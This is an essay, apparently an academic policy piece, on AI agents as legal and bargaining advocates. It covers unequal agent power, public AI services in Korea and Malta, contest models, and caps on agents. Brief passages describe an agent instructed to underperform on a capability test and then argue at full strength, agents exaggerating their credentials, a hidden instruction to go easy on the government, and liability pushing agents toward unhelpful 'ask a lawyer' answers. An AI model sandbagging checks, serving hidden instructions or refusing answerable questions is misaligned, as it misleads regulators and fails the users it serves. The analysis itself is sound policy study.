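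Cheaper AI makes opponents more equal only if extra AI work eventually stops being useful. If a tenant spends $20 on AI and her landlord spends $500, the landlord can buy 25 times as much work, whatever the price.

Suppose the deposit dispute involves 20 useful tasks, such as finding the right clause in the lease, dating the photographs and asking for the repair log. At $4 a task, the tenant can afford five and the landlord can afford all 20. At $1, she can afford all 20 too, and his extra money gives him no further advantage. But if he can also spend it on filing motions that she has to answer, or on rehearsing the hearing hundreds of times, lower prices let him do much more of both. Cheap agents should therefore do most to equalise small disputes that involve a limited amount of work, and least to equalise disputes where one side can keep making work for the other.

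In the federal courts, docket entries per case in the first 180 days rose by 38% when someone had no lawyer and by 23% when both sides had one. Shah and Levy see a possible arms race, in which both sides file more and more without settling more disputes. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe the same process in other institutions in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay on Schneier on Security. Brazil's courts, for example, began using AI to sort cases and then received more cases that people had prepared with AI. Schneier and Sanders expect any advantage for one side to be temporary, while the companies that sell the models profit whichever side is ahead.

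The mix of outcomes for people without lawyers has improved slightly, which suggests that the gap may have narrowed a little, but they still rarely win outright, so much of the gap remains. Lower prices have done more to get people into court than to make them equal to their opponents there. Even a free agent would not help a defendant in Los Angeles who never opens the letter telling her that a creditor has sued her.

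## Would publicly provided AI advocates restore parity?

A free AI agent could help that defendant if it did not depend on her opening the letter. *Agentic Inequality* suggests that public agents could pursue people's entitlements without waiting for a request. Similarly, a public agent with access to court records could text her that a creditor has sued her, ask whether she has already paid, and draft a reply before the deadline. Because so few defendants in these cases respond, a mediocre agent that contacts them would probably do more good than an excellent one that waits to be asked.

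Such an agent would guarantee her a minimum quality of representation. Whether it would also make her roughly the creditor's equal depends on how the creditor responds.

### Four ways to provide an agent

A government could run an agent itself, give people vouchers for private ones, pay legal aid offices to use AI for their clients, or fund an open model that anyone can build on.

The ideal of universal basic agency, from *Agentic Inequality*, gives a general argument for doing at least one of these. The paper treats access to an agent as what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want from life, so justice entitles everyone to a good enough agent. It leaves open how good the agent must be and whether the state should run it or subsidise private ones.

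Rawls allowed unequal incomes if the worst-off gained from them, but he required equal basic liberties. How much equality the argument supports therefore depends on which of these primary goods an agent's help resembles. An agent that finds a cheaper internet plan is like extra income, so a minimum may be enough. An agent that argues an eviction case helps the tenant use her legal rights, so the argument for equality is stronger.

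Krier compares his baseline service for poorer people to public defenders, whom American governments pay to represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer. He also suggests vouchers that people could spend on the agent of their choice, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers. He would be generous with credits for matters such as healthcare and legal representation, but not for arguments about parking. Alternatively, everyone could get the same monthly allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so that officials wouldn't have to decide which needs are essential. The tenant might prefer the allowance, but if she had already used it up when her landlord sued her, she would have none left for her defence that month.

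Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, worry more about who controls the agent. They expect the companies that dominate search and online shopping to offer "platform agents", which stand between buyers and sellers and serve the company. An "agent advocate" would act only for its user. A small firm could build one on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would then be vulnerable to changes in that company's strategy. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar therefore want democratic governments to fund open models that complement those of private laboratories. They also want affordable computing power, because they doubt that people will soon be able to run a good enough agent on their own devices.

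Websites can refuse to deal with an agent, whoever supplies it. Pattison and colleagues note that many platforms ban automated access in their terms of service. They also see a standard emerging from Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's. If the landlord's repair portal admits only humans, the tenant's free agent can't download the repair log. The "right to an agent" that Krier suggests would be of little use to her unless the agent also had a right of access.

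### What governments and legal aid offices have tried

South Korea has the most ambitious scheme. It plans to launch AI for All, a free service from three teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The service will combine general chatbots with agents that connect to government systems. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reports that the plan also includes agents that make reservations and payments by messenger, phone call or text message. A phone call could reach people who would never install an app.

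The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet on 1 December that the technology would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). The next day he said its quality was on a par with global companies' services. A tenant can't infer from either description how well the agent would do against her landlord's, because general capability is a poor guide to bargaining skill.

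Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimated the capacity of the 256 Nvidia chips that the government plans to lend each operator, which gives a sense of what free and unlimited use could mean. Running a medium-sized model, the chips could generate about 2.56 million tokens (fragments of words) a second, or 221 billion a day. If peak demand is six times the average, the operator can use only a sixth of that daily capacity, about 37 billion tokens. That would be enough for 18.4 million people if each asked four questions a day and each answer took 500 tokens.

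Agents use far more tokens. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens to prepare a deposit dispute. The same chips could handle about 184,000 disputes a day, which is plenty for something that happens to most tenants once every few years. But if the agent also rehearsed each hearing a thousand times, at 20,000 tokens a rehearsal, the number would fall to about 1,800. The Korean scheme could therefore provide a decent agent for nearly everyone with a dispute long before it could match what a determined landlord might buy. The number of disputes handled would fall with larger models and rise with operators' own investments. Han (2026) reports in *Can AI be a public utility?* that the government also plans to cover operating costs from 2027.

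Malta's scheme is closer to a voucher. Residents who complete three short courses on AI receive a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal. In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people registered and 15,839 finished, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, in a country of a little over half a million people. Take-up has been high for an optional course, but enrolment requires an electronic identity account (Quartz, 2026), and people who ignore letters from a court may also ignore an invitation to an online course. Malaysia's offer is instead limited to people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026).

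These figures count people with access, but don't show whether they paid less rent or won more cases. Haggard (2026) makes a similar point about Korea in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*. A government can deliver access by choosing operators and supplying chips, but whether people gain depends on how AI affects their work and the decisions others make about them. In American courts, *The New Pro Se* found that AI had enabled more people to draft complaints without a matching rise in successful ones.

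Legal aid offices reach fewer people, but they add a lawyer who can check the agent's work before a client relies on it. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) describes a field study by Chien and Kim, who gave legal aid professionals generative AI tools for a month. Afterward, 90% of participants reported higher productivity and 75% intended to keep using the tools. These figures reflect participants' impressions and don't measure results for clients.

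If the impressions are accurate, AI would probably help mainly by letting lawyers represent more clients. A lawyer with 1,500 hours a year who spends 20 hours on each eviction can represent 75 tenants. If AI cuts the time to 15 hours, she can represent 100. The 25 extra tenants would have an adequate advocate instead of none, and the other 75 would get much the same help as before.

### Can a public agent oppose the government?

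Korea's service will answer tax questions, which is convenient for someone who wants to know which form to use. But a taxpayer who disputes her bill would be taking advice from the government, her opponent in the dispute. President Lee Jae-myung has also suggested a "data dividend" for users who share records of how they use AI. A taxpayer who fears that the tax office will see her questions may not ask the ones that matter most to her case.

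American public defenders have long faced this conflict, because the state that pays them also prosecutes their clients. In *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a public defender does not act for the state when she represents a client, and that the state must respect her professional independence. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid anyone who pays a client's lawyer to direct the lawyer's judgment, and they protect the client's confidences from the payer. The association also recommends that a nonpartisan board oversee defenders' offices.

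A government could adopt similar rules for a public agent. An independent board would control its instructions, and no ministry could read its conversations. But an agent might follow a hidden instruction to go easy on the tax office, whereas a public defender can refuse an improper order or tell her client about it. One change to the agent's instructions would also affect every user at once. The board would need to publish the instructions and let outsiders test the agent. A researcher could give it two disputes over an unpaid bill that differ only in the opponent, a government department in one and a private company in the other, and see whether it argues less hard against the department.

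Independence also requires money that the opponent can't easily withhold. Philadelphia's poorly paid appointed lawyers also had a duty to serve their clients, but they did worse than the public defenders. Krier concedes that a government can always go back on its promises, because nobody stands above it to enforce them. He hopes more transparency would make breaking them more politically damaging.

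When two defendants blame each other, a public defenders' office usually avoids the conflict of interest by representing only one, and the court appoints an outside lawyer for the other. A public AI service could likewise give people a voucher for a private agent whenever their opponent is the state. The government would still influence the budget, but in a tax dispute, the tax office would no longer have a say in how the taxpayer's agent argued.

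### Dependence on one company, and bad advice

Vouchers create a different dependence, on the company that supplies the AI. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI* reports that Malta's government refused to publish its contract with OpenAI because of commercially sensitive information, but offered to show it to an opposition politician in confidence. Outsiders therefore can't check what happens under the contract if OpenAI raises its price or changes the product. *Agentic Inequality* warns that government-guaranteed access through a single provider could weaken competition and worsen inequality. If the service failed, the users with the fewest alternatives would suffer most.

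Malta offers a choice of two companies' products, and Korea has gone further. Rules that its government set out in July require each operator to send at least 30% of its service's AI usage to Korean models from other companies. But at least half of the models in each service must also be Korean, which could prevent some users from getting a better foreign model. Kapoor and colleagues would also require companies to let users take their data with them, because an agent that has learned about someone for years is hard to replace. An open model would be a fallback if a company withdrew, though somebody would still have to pay to run it.

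Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open models do not guarantee loyalty. Researchers don't yet know how to make an agent reliably serve its principal, and a firm that starts by building loyal agents may later find it more profitable to sell access to its users. Certificates could confirm that an agent had met a standard of loyalty, and independent clearinghouses could monitor transactions for fraud and collusion. These measures would help the tenant detect a disloyal agent, but they would not improve a loyal agent's ability to argue.

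A loyal agent can still give bad advice. In 2024, reporters at The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot for businesses wrongly told them that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. A tenant who loses her home because of such an error needs somebody to compensate her. In *Ferri v. Ackerman* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that federal law does not protect court-appointed defence lawyers from malpractice suits, so public funding alone is no reason to leave clients without a remedy.

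Compensation could be affordable. Suppose a public agent handles 100,000 deposit disputes and its bad advice costs the tenant $1,500 in 2% of them. Repaying all 2,000 tenants would cost $3 million, or $30 per dispute. It is harder to keep liability from making the agent too cautious. A provider that pays for wrong answers but not for unhelpful ones has a reason to make its agent answer difficult questions with "ask a lawyer", which doesn't help a tenant who can't afford one. A fund that compensated tenants without penalizing the provider for every honest mistake would reduce this incentive, and a legal aid lawyer could take over the cases that were too risky for the agent.

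### What happens when the other side responds

Even a loyal and careful agent may not give the tenant parity, because her landlord can react to it. A simple contest shows how. Suppose each side's chance of winning the $1,500 deposit equals its share of the total effort. If the tenant puts in *x* units and the landlord *y*, her chance is:

*p* = *x* / (*x* + *y*)

If a party puts in 1 unit of effort against her opponent's 4, she has a 20% chance of winning. A public agent that raises her effort to 4 units raises her chance to 50%. If her opponent then raises his effort to 16 units, her chance falls back to 20%. She now has a much better agent, perhaps a sufficient one, but she is no more likely to win than she was at the start.

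The landlord won't necessarily go that far, because effort costs money. If winning is worth *V* to him and a unit of effort costs *c*, he does best by choosing:

*y* = √(*Vx*/*c*) − *x*

At $60 a unit, this gives him 4 units against her 1, as in the example. When the public agent raises her total to 4, his best reply is 6 units. Ten more, for a total of 16, would cost him $600 and raise his chance from 60% to 80%, which is worth only $300. Her chance therefore settles at 40%.

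A fall in the price of AI can undo this improvement. The table shows the effect of a drop from $60 a unit to $15.

| | Price per unit | Tenant's effort | Landlord's effort | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public agent | $60 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Public agent, before the landlord reacts | $60 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Public agent, after he reacts | $60 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Price falls, public agent stays the same | $15 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
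| Price falls, public budget stays the same | $15 | 16 | 24 | 40% |

If a government guarantees the tenant a particular model, her chances will decline as AI gets cheaper, even though her agent is as good as ever. It is better to guarantee a budget and keep using it to buy more or better AI.

However, the public can't cut its budget without lowering the tenant's chance of winning. When the landlord responds optimally, her chance is √(*cx*/*V*), where *cx* is the cost of her agent's effort. Keeping her chance at *p* therefore costs the public *p*²*V*. A 40% chance costs 16% of what is at stake, or $240 for the deposit, and a 50% chance costs 25%, or $375. These amounts don't depend on the price of AI, because a lower price also reduces the landlord's costs.

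This conflicts with Krier's expectation that the cost of baseline agents will approach zero. He observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But unlike a phone, an advocate often becomes less useful when the other side has a better one. Krier is right about the cost of a given level of help but too optimistic about the cost of parity, at least in disputes where more effort always improves the chance of winning.

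The public agent has some value even when the landlord responds. The landlord expected to gain $960 from the original contest and now expects only $540, so he has more reason to settle or to return the deposit without a fight. But if they do fight, the two sides' efforts cost $600 instead of $300.

### When is a floor enough?

The contest leaves out the merits of the case and assumes that the hundredth hour of work is as good as the first. We can change both assumptions by writing the tenant's chance as:

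*p* = *mxʳ* / (*mxʳ* + *yʳ*)

Here *m* measures how strong her case is, with 1 for an even case, and *r* measures how much extra effort helps. If *r* is 1, we have the original contest. If *r* is close to zero, extra effort hardly matters once both sides have done the basics. The table gives her chance of winning when she has 4 units and the landlord has 16. For comparison, the last row gives her chance when both sides put in equal effort.

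| | Even case (*m* = 1) | Strong case for the tenant (*m* = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra effort helps fully (*r* = 1) | 20% | 69% |
| Extra effort helps less (*r* = 0.5) | 33% | 82% |
| Extra effort hardly helps (*r* = 0.1) | 47% | 89% |
| Equal effort | 50% | 90% |

A strong case does not by itself make up for a weak agent unless the case is overwhelming. The tenant in the top row is 21 percentage points less likely to win than she would be with equal effort. If *m* were 100, she would win 96% of the time against 16 units and 99% against equal effort. A floor is also nearly as good as parity when extra effort soon stops helping, even if the case is close.

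Many small disputes probably fit the bottom half of the table. In a dispute over a damaged floor, the only evidence may be a dated photograph and a repair log, and the landlord's agent can't add much by rereading them. Running more copies of the agent wouldn't help the landlord much either, because similar agents soon stop adding anything new. If the judge herself orders production of the repair log, extra effort is worth even less.

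A floor also works well in markets with real competition, because the efficiency and consent defences require only that the tenant's agent be competent. In court, a competent public agent would also be enough for Fuller's argument, but the claim that advocates cancel out each other's biases would still fail where the landlord's agent could overwhelm the tenant's.

Suttle and Lillis's experiment with AI judges suggests that close appeals and complicated cases look more like the top row. If a landlord would gain $40,000 from an eviction because he could sell the building empty, an even contest would cost $10,000 under the formula. Few governments would pay that for every such case, so these disputes would need both a floor and some limit on what the landlord's side can do.

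## Would capping or matching the stronger side's agent restore parity?

Limiting what the landlord may spend would make parity much cheaper. If the court allowed each side only $500 of AI work in the eviction case, the public could match the landlord's spending with $500 instead of $10,000. A limit like this is a capability cap, which restricts the model, computation or number of agents that a party may use in a contest.

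### Limits proposed for lawyers

Wertheimer would reduce the richer side's resources in each case to match the poorer side's. If the tenant had only a weak free model, the landlord could use nothing better. Agmon grants that this closes the gap between the two sides without imposing a single limit on every kind of dispute. But when the poorer side can't afford adequate help, the judge hears two weak cases, while disputes between rich parties remain much better argued. The landlord could also reasonably complain that the rule denied him adequate representation just because his opponent lacked it.

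Agmon therefore sets a minimum level of resources for each type of case before he reduces anyone's. The state would work out what an eviction or a libel suit normally requires and pay for people who couldn't afford that much. If one party still had a significant advantage, the court would reduce it. Where one side needs more resources than the other, the minimum can be based on the greater need. In the deposit dispute, for example, both agents might get the budget that the landlord needs to show what damaged the floor.

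Agmon is less sure what to do when both parties are rich. Neither has an unfair advantage, and their spending may attract talented people to the law, but a long, expensive trial uses court time that other people need. AI makes this worry more serious, because two companies with unlimited agents could file more than any judge can read.

Wertheimer and Agmon would restrict only what a party brings to a particular case. The legal philosopher Frederick Wilmot-Smith goes further in *Equal Justice* (2019), which Gilles and Friedman describe and criticise in *Examining the Case for Socialized Law*. He would give everyone the same amount of legal resources, adjusted for their circumstances, by capping lawyers' fees, forbidding clients to pay more privately, and banning arbitration, in which the parties hire their own judge. The AI equivalent would be to give everyone an equal allowance of legal computing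 and ban them from buying more.

In The New Republic's *The Case for Socialized Law*, the journalist Noam Scheiber proposes spending limits that vary with the criminal charge or the size of the civil claim, with subsidies for people who can't afford to spend up to the limit. He expects that if the rich had to rely on the same resources as everyone else, they would soon press for a higher limit, and the subsidies would rise with it. Landlords who had to use the same court-approved model as their tenants would likewise have a reason to demand a good one.

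### Four kinds of cap on AI

The simplest cap would require both sides to use the same model, but they would still have different data and different skill at giving instructions. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash played both buyer and seller in 432 negotiations, of which 180 ended in agreement and 237 in one side walking away. Even with the same model on both sides, results varied with the language, English or Korean, and with the persona assigned to the buyer's agent. The experiment doesn't show that speakers of either language would lose to speakers of the other.

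A court could instead limit computation. If, as before, preparing the deposit dispute takes 200,000 tokens and each rehearsal takes 20,000, a budget of 300,000 would let the landlord prepare properly and rehearse five times, but not a thousand. Since a strong model does more with each token than a weak one, the court would also have to limit how strong a model could be used.

Limiting the number of agents would achieve less by itself. One agent can try in sequence the ten lines of argument that ten agents would try at once, so the limit mainly slows the landlord down. The delay matters in a live negotiation but not in a six-month lawsuit.

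Kapoor and colleagues suggest a way to match agents without a general cap. Each agent would carry a credential describing its underlying design, main abilities and the tools it could use. A user could then tell her agent to deal only with agents of the same capability level, and the clearinghouses monitoring transactions could enforce her choice. Kapoor and colleagues think this might reduce the risk of an arms race. Pattison and colleagues also mention matching, along with baseline services, as a remedy for unequal agents, but warn that a solution is "not likely to come easily".

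With matching, the weaker party could miss some good offers. Suppose ten shops can overhaul a customer's bicycle, and only two use agents as weak as hers. If she refuses to deal with the other eight, she gives up most of the competition that would keep her price down. If thousands of customers refused, however, shops would have a reason to keep a weaker agent available. Matching by choice wouldn't help a tenant whose landlord sues her, because she can't pick a different opponent. A court would have to make him use an agent of her level.

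### Who gains from levelling down?

Taking a better agent away from a landlord would be levelling down, and the usual objection to levelling down is that it takes something from one person without helping anyone else. Agmon replies that the objection doesn't apply within a trial, because any chance of winning that the landlord loses goes to the tenant. Scheiber compares legal spending to votes rather than to medical care. Bill Gates's medical care doesn't make anyone else sicker, but giving him three votes would make everyone else's vote count for less.

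This reply shows that levelling down benefits someone, but not that she deserved it. As Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects, the extra cases the stronger side wins may be ones it ought to win.

A cap can also save both sides money. Suppose again that each side's chance of winning the $1,500 deposit equals its share of the total effort. If both pay the same price for effort and can spend freely, each does best to spend $375 when the other does. Together they spend half the deposit fighting over it, and each has an even chance of winning. With a cap of $100, their chances are still even and each saves $275. But the cap must be high enough for each side to present a proper case, or the judge will know less than before.

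Another objection is that people should be free to spend more on a case they care about more. Agmon responds with an example of two women who face identical theft charges. One is rich and puts everything she has into her defence. The other is poor, belongs to a minority group, and spends nothing because she thinks the system is rigged against her. The court will probably treat them differently, and Agmon doubts that the difference in how much they cared could justify this. Similarly, a tenant who has given up on the courts doesn't have a weaker case as a result.

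Agmon's reply is less convincing in bargaining, where a better agent can increase the surplus as well as take more of it. Suppose the landlord's better agent would propose the two-year lease, which raises the surplus from $300 to $360 a month, while a weaker agent would miss it.

| | Total surplus | Tenant's gain | Landlord's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap holds both sides to the weaker agent | $300 | $150 | $150 |
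| No cap, landlord gets 60% | $360 | $144 | $216 |
| No cap, landlord gets 55% | $360 | $162 | $198 |
| Both sides have the better agent | $360 | $180 | $180 |

If the landlord would otherwise get 60%, the cap gains the tenant $6 a month and costs him $66. If he would get only 55%, the cap makes both of them worse off, which is exactly what the objection to levelling down predicts. In general, suppose the better agent raises the surplus from *S* to *T* and wins its principal a share *s*. The cap helps the weaker side only if:

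(1 − *s*)*T* < *S*/2

A better agent doesn't always enlarge the surplus, though. In the supply-chain experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly took a larger share of an unchanged total from GPT-5-mini, while the stronger agents that Zhang and colleagues studied also increased the total. Agmon's reply therefore applies fairly well to haggling over a single price, where the surplus has little room to grow, but less well to contracts with many terms.

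The tenant does best in the last row of the table, where nobody has given anything up. Agmon sets aside raising everyone's representation to the level of the rich because the public couldn't pay for it. That is a good reason when the representatives are human lawyers, but a copy of a model costs far less than a lawyer's time. For an ordinary lease, it would make more sense to give the tenant the better agent than to take it from the landlord.

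### Would limits reach the right cases?

Gilles and Friedman share Wilmot-Smith's anger at unequal justice but reject his remedy. They describe themselves as liberals who want to raise the floor for poor people, and they expect anyone who also wants a ceiling to prove that it would help.

Their main doubt is about who the poor face in court. In disputes over welfare benefits, child custody or imprisonment, the opponent is often the state, and Wilmot-Smith doesn't propose to limit its lawyers. Private opponents such as insurers, property managers and debt collectors mostly use ordinary lawyers. They win because they bring the same kind of case repeatedly and the other side usually has no lawyer, and taking elite lawyers away from the rich would remove neither advantage.

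The debt cases in Los Angeles support this criticism, because a cap on the creditor's model would not help the 94% of defendants who never respond. But the argument that routine opponents use ordinary lawyers may not hold for AI. A debt collector wouldn't hire a star lawyer to recover $900, but it could use an excellent model in every such case, because each extra copy costs little. The gap in quality could therefore grow in the cases where Gilles and Friedman think it is small.

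Wilmot-Smith also argues that rich clients hoard legal talent. Gilles and Friedman answer that lawyers for the rich do different work. A merger specialist who lost her private clients would be more likely to join an investment bank than to defend people against deportation. Computing power is easier to redirect, because the chips used to rehearse a landlord's hearing could be used to prepare a tenant's defence. Since a shortage of computing helped delay cheap access to OpenAI's Dots, limiting heavy users could free some capacity for others. But tenants would benefit only if somebody paid for them to use it.

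Gilles and Friedman would first try spending more on legal aid. In 2017, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid across the United States, had a budget of $410 million, less than the revenue of any one of the top 100 law firms. They ask what $4 billion or $40 billion might achieve. That much money would probably do a great deal for people who now have no lawyer, but a guaranteed minimum of help would not by itself create parity when the other side can keep adding effort.

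### What existing limits have achieved

Some small-claims courts already forbid lawyers. Scheiber cites them as proof that societies accept limits on representation when they want ordinary people to be able to speak for themselves. But he admits that no government could stop a rich person from getting informal advice from a lawyer friend before the hearing.

Since 2013, judges in England and Wales have approved a budget for each side in advance in many larger civil cases. A side can spend more than its budget, but if it wins, it usually can't recover the excess from the loser. This reduces what a poorer party risks by going to court, but it doesn't close the gap in representation. Under a similar rule for AI, a landlord could still use an agent to rehearse his case a thousand times, though he might not be able to charge the tenant for it.

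Limits on American campaign donations show how donors can get around a rule. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on what candidates could spend but upheld limits on what donors could give them. Much of the money now goes to outside groups, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Likewise, if a court capped the landlord's agent, a landlords' association could use a stronger agent to prepare arguments for all its members.

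The clearest measurements come from high-speed trading, where firms race to act first when a share price changes. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, identified both the winners and losers of each race by using London Stock Exchange message records that included failed attempts to trade. For a typical large British company, there was about one race a minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The researchers estimated that the races were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, and that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

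The American exchange IEX tries to reduce this advantage by delaying incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. The delay applies to everyone, so a fast firm's order still arrives before a slow firm's, but the exchange has time to update certain waiting orders before anyone can trade against an outdated price. Fast firms can still exploit their speed on other exchanges. Some economists would go further and replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, in which arriving a millionth of a second early would rarely matter.

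Both methods make speed less profitable without limiting what a firm may spend on it. This is easier to enforce than a spending limit because the exchange controls its own rules and doesn't have to inspect anyone's computers. A court could copy this approach by limiting the length of filings, fixing the questions in advance and ordering the landlord to produce the repair log. These measures would make rehearsals less useful to him, though he could still buy a thousand of them.

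### Can a court enforce a cap on AI?

A cap on the model itself needs a way to rank models, and general ability is a poor measure of how well a model bargains. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 in a buying and selling game. When they sold in English, GPT-4o scored 19 to 20 on the paper's measure of the seller's advantage and GPT-3.5 scored less than 1. But GPT-3.5 did much better than GPT-4o as a buyer. Both models are obsolete, but the result suggests a regulator would need to rank models separately for each role. A size limit would also miss small models trained specifically to bargain, one of which beat GPT-5.4.

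Parties may also lie about their agents in their credentials. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) warns that malicious agents may exaggerate their abilities. It recommends checking their claims against past behaviour, auditable records or remote attestation, which lets a computer prove what software it is running. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol that checks whether a credential is authentic, belongs to the agent presenting it and matches what that agent has permission to do.

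In a matching scheme, however, the landlord would want his agent to look weaker than it is. He could instruct it to do badly on a test and then argue at full strength in court. Remote attestation would help more than a test score, because it would show which model he was running. But it wouldn't show how good that model was at arguing about damaged floors.

Even a perfect check on the agent in the courtroom would miss preparation elsewhere. At home, the landlord could ask a stronger model for a strategy and paste it into his permitted agent's instructions. Banning specialised tools might not help much either. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compared Trucey, an AI coach based on negotiation theory, with ordinary ChatGPT as preparation for a difficult conversation at work. It found no statistically significant difference between the two for most outcomes. Without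 special instructions, ChatGPT also included several ideas from negotiation theory in its advice.

Parties may also leave the courts. Agmon acknowledges that rich people might respond to limits by using private arbitration, and Wilmot-Smith would ban such arbitration for related reasons. Gilles and Friedman doubt that companies are abandoning the courts, citing a survey of lawyers at large American companies in which half said their company was disinclined to use arbitration in future. This is only partly reassuring, because those companies were choosing between arbitration and courts without a cap.

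Gilles and Friedman are more worried about companies that use standard contracts to force other people into arbitration. A federal study in 2015 found that arbitration clauses covered 99.9% of the American mobile phone market, and a later estimate found that such clauses bound more than 60 million workers. Many of the clauses ban group lawsuits, which makes small claims too expensive to bring. A landlord could put a similar clause in every lease and, where the law allowed it, keep disputes out of a court that capped his AI agent. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to any arbitration that one party imposed on the other in a standard contract.

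### The poisoned apple

A regulator who sets rules for AI agents also has to respond to new models, and parties can exploit this. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows how, using simulations based on more than 580,000 decisions by 13 language models. Two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to represent them. A regulator chooses the rules under which the models deal, such as whether they may exchange messages and how long they may bargain. For each set of rules, the paper works out which models Alice and Bob would choose so that neither could gain by switching alone. The regulator then picks the rules that give the fairest result.

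In the main example, Alice and Bob start with four models and have to divide a sum. The fairest rules give Alice 0.49 of it and Bob 0.50, for a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob may also use. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would switch to the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore moves to different rules, under which fairness is 0.990 and neither party wants the new model. Because the release changes the rules, Alice's share rises to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46, even though neither uses the new model.

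The researchers repeated the exercise in more than 50,000 simulated games. In about a third of the cases where a new model helped one party and hurt the other, neither party ended up using it. Leaving the rules unchanged didn't solve the problem, because the regulator's measure of success then got worse in about 40% of cases. The researchers added each new model to the game themselves, so these figures show how often companies would have the opportunity to release a model for this purpose, not how often they would do so.

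A regulator that can ban particular models could defeat this version of the trick by banning the fifth model and keeping the original rules. But a cap that depends on what other models are available could be manipulated in a new way. Suppose a court lets landlords use any model that scores up to ten points above the best free one on an official test. A company that sells agents to landlords could release a free model that scores well on the test but argues badly in practice. Tenants would ignore it, but its score would raise the cap, so landlords could legally use a stronger model. To prevent this, the court could tie the cap to the model that tenants actually use and review the cap on fixed dates.

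### Where a cap is most defensible

Gilles and Friedman warn that abolishing the private market for lawyers would harm innovation, because companies need specialist legal help to develop medicines, financial services and transport. Expensive advocacy can also uncover defects in the law. Scheiber describes Jeffrey Skilling, the former head of the energy company Enron, who was convicted of fraud and spent more than $65 million on his lawyers. They found a flaw in a statute the government had used against him and got his 24-year sentence cut roughly in half. Scheiber uses the case to show what only the rich can buy, but later defendants also benefit when a court corrects a vague law.

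A cap on AI in one type of case would give up much less than Wilmot-Smith's plan. Developers have many reasons to improve their models besides winning evictions, so a cap would mainly set back specialised litigation tools. Without a cap, both sides may pay for much work that only cancels out the other side's. A cap does little harm when the extra work would mostly do this, as with the landlord's thousand rehearsals. It should be higher or absent when the extra work might find new evidence or a better reading of the law.

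Caps are least defensible in competitive markets. A customer who can compare ten shops needs a competent agent but doesn't need the shops' agents to be weaker, and a cap could leave both sides with a worse deal. Caps are also risky for criminal defendants. Agmon would level down a rich defendant's representation as long as it remained adequate, but if the state set the standard for adequacy too low, an innocent person could go to prison.

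The argument for capping or matching agents is stronger in small civil disputes over a fixed sum. In a dispute over a rental deposit, a court could give both parties the same agent and the same budget, and accept only short filings made through its own system. The landlord might still prepare with a better model, but he would have few chances to use its help.

A cap would be easiest for a government to impose on its own agents. When a benefits office or tax authority opposes an individual, the government can order it to use an agent no stronger than the one it offers the public, and an independent auditor can inspect its records. Such an office can't move the dispute to private arbitration or hire a better agent with its own money. Agmon's reform already levels down the state when the state has the advantage. This answers Gilles and Friedman's complaint that limits on rich litigants don't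 affect the state, which is often the opponent poor people face.

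## How should a partisan agent treat a weaker opponent?

If no court or regulator has narrowed the gap between two agents, the weaker side's protection depends on how the stronger agent behaves. Suppose another tenant has told her agent only to renew her lease, without setting a limit on the rent. The landlord's agent opens at $2,400 a month and expects to come down, since similar flats nearby rent for $1,750 to $1,850. Her agent replies that $2,400 sounds reasonable and asks for the paperwork. She would pay $6,600 a year above the top of the normal range. The landlord's agent hasn't lied, but it can see that its opponent doesn't know the market.

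An agent negotiating rent for a landlord could take the deal even if the tenant is outmatched. It could instead hold back in proportion to how outmatched the tenant is. Or it could stop bargaining for the landlord alone and let a neutral mediator propose the rent.

### The argument for taking the deal

Monroe Freedman was the best-known defender of full zeal among American legal scholars. In a 1966 article on criminal defence, he argued that a lawyer must sometimes discredit a witness the lawyer knows is telling the truth. More generally, he argued from the client's autonomy. The law leaves people free to do many things that others disapprove of, and they often need a lawyer's help to do them. A lawyer who withholds lawful help on moral grounds therefore takes away some of the client's freedom. By this reasoning, the landlord's agent should accept the $2,400 if local law permits that rent.

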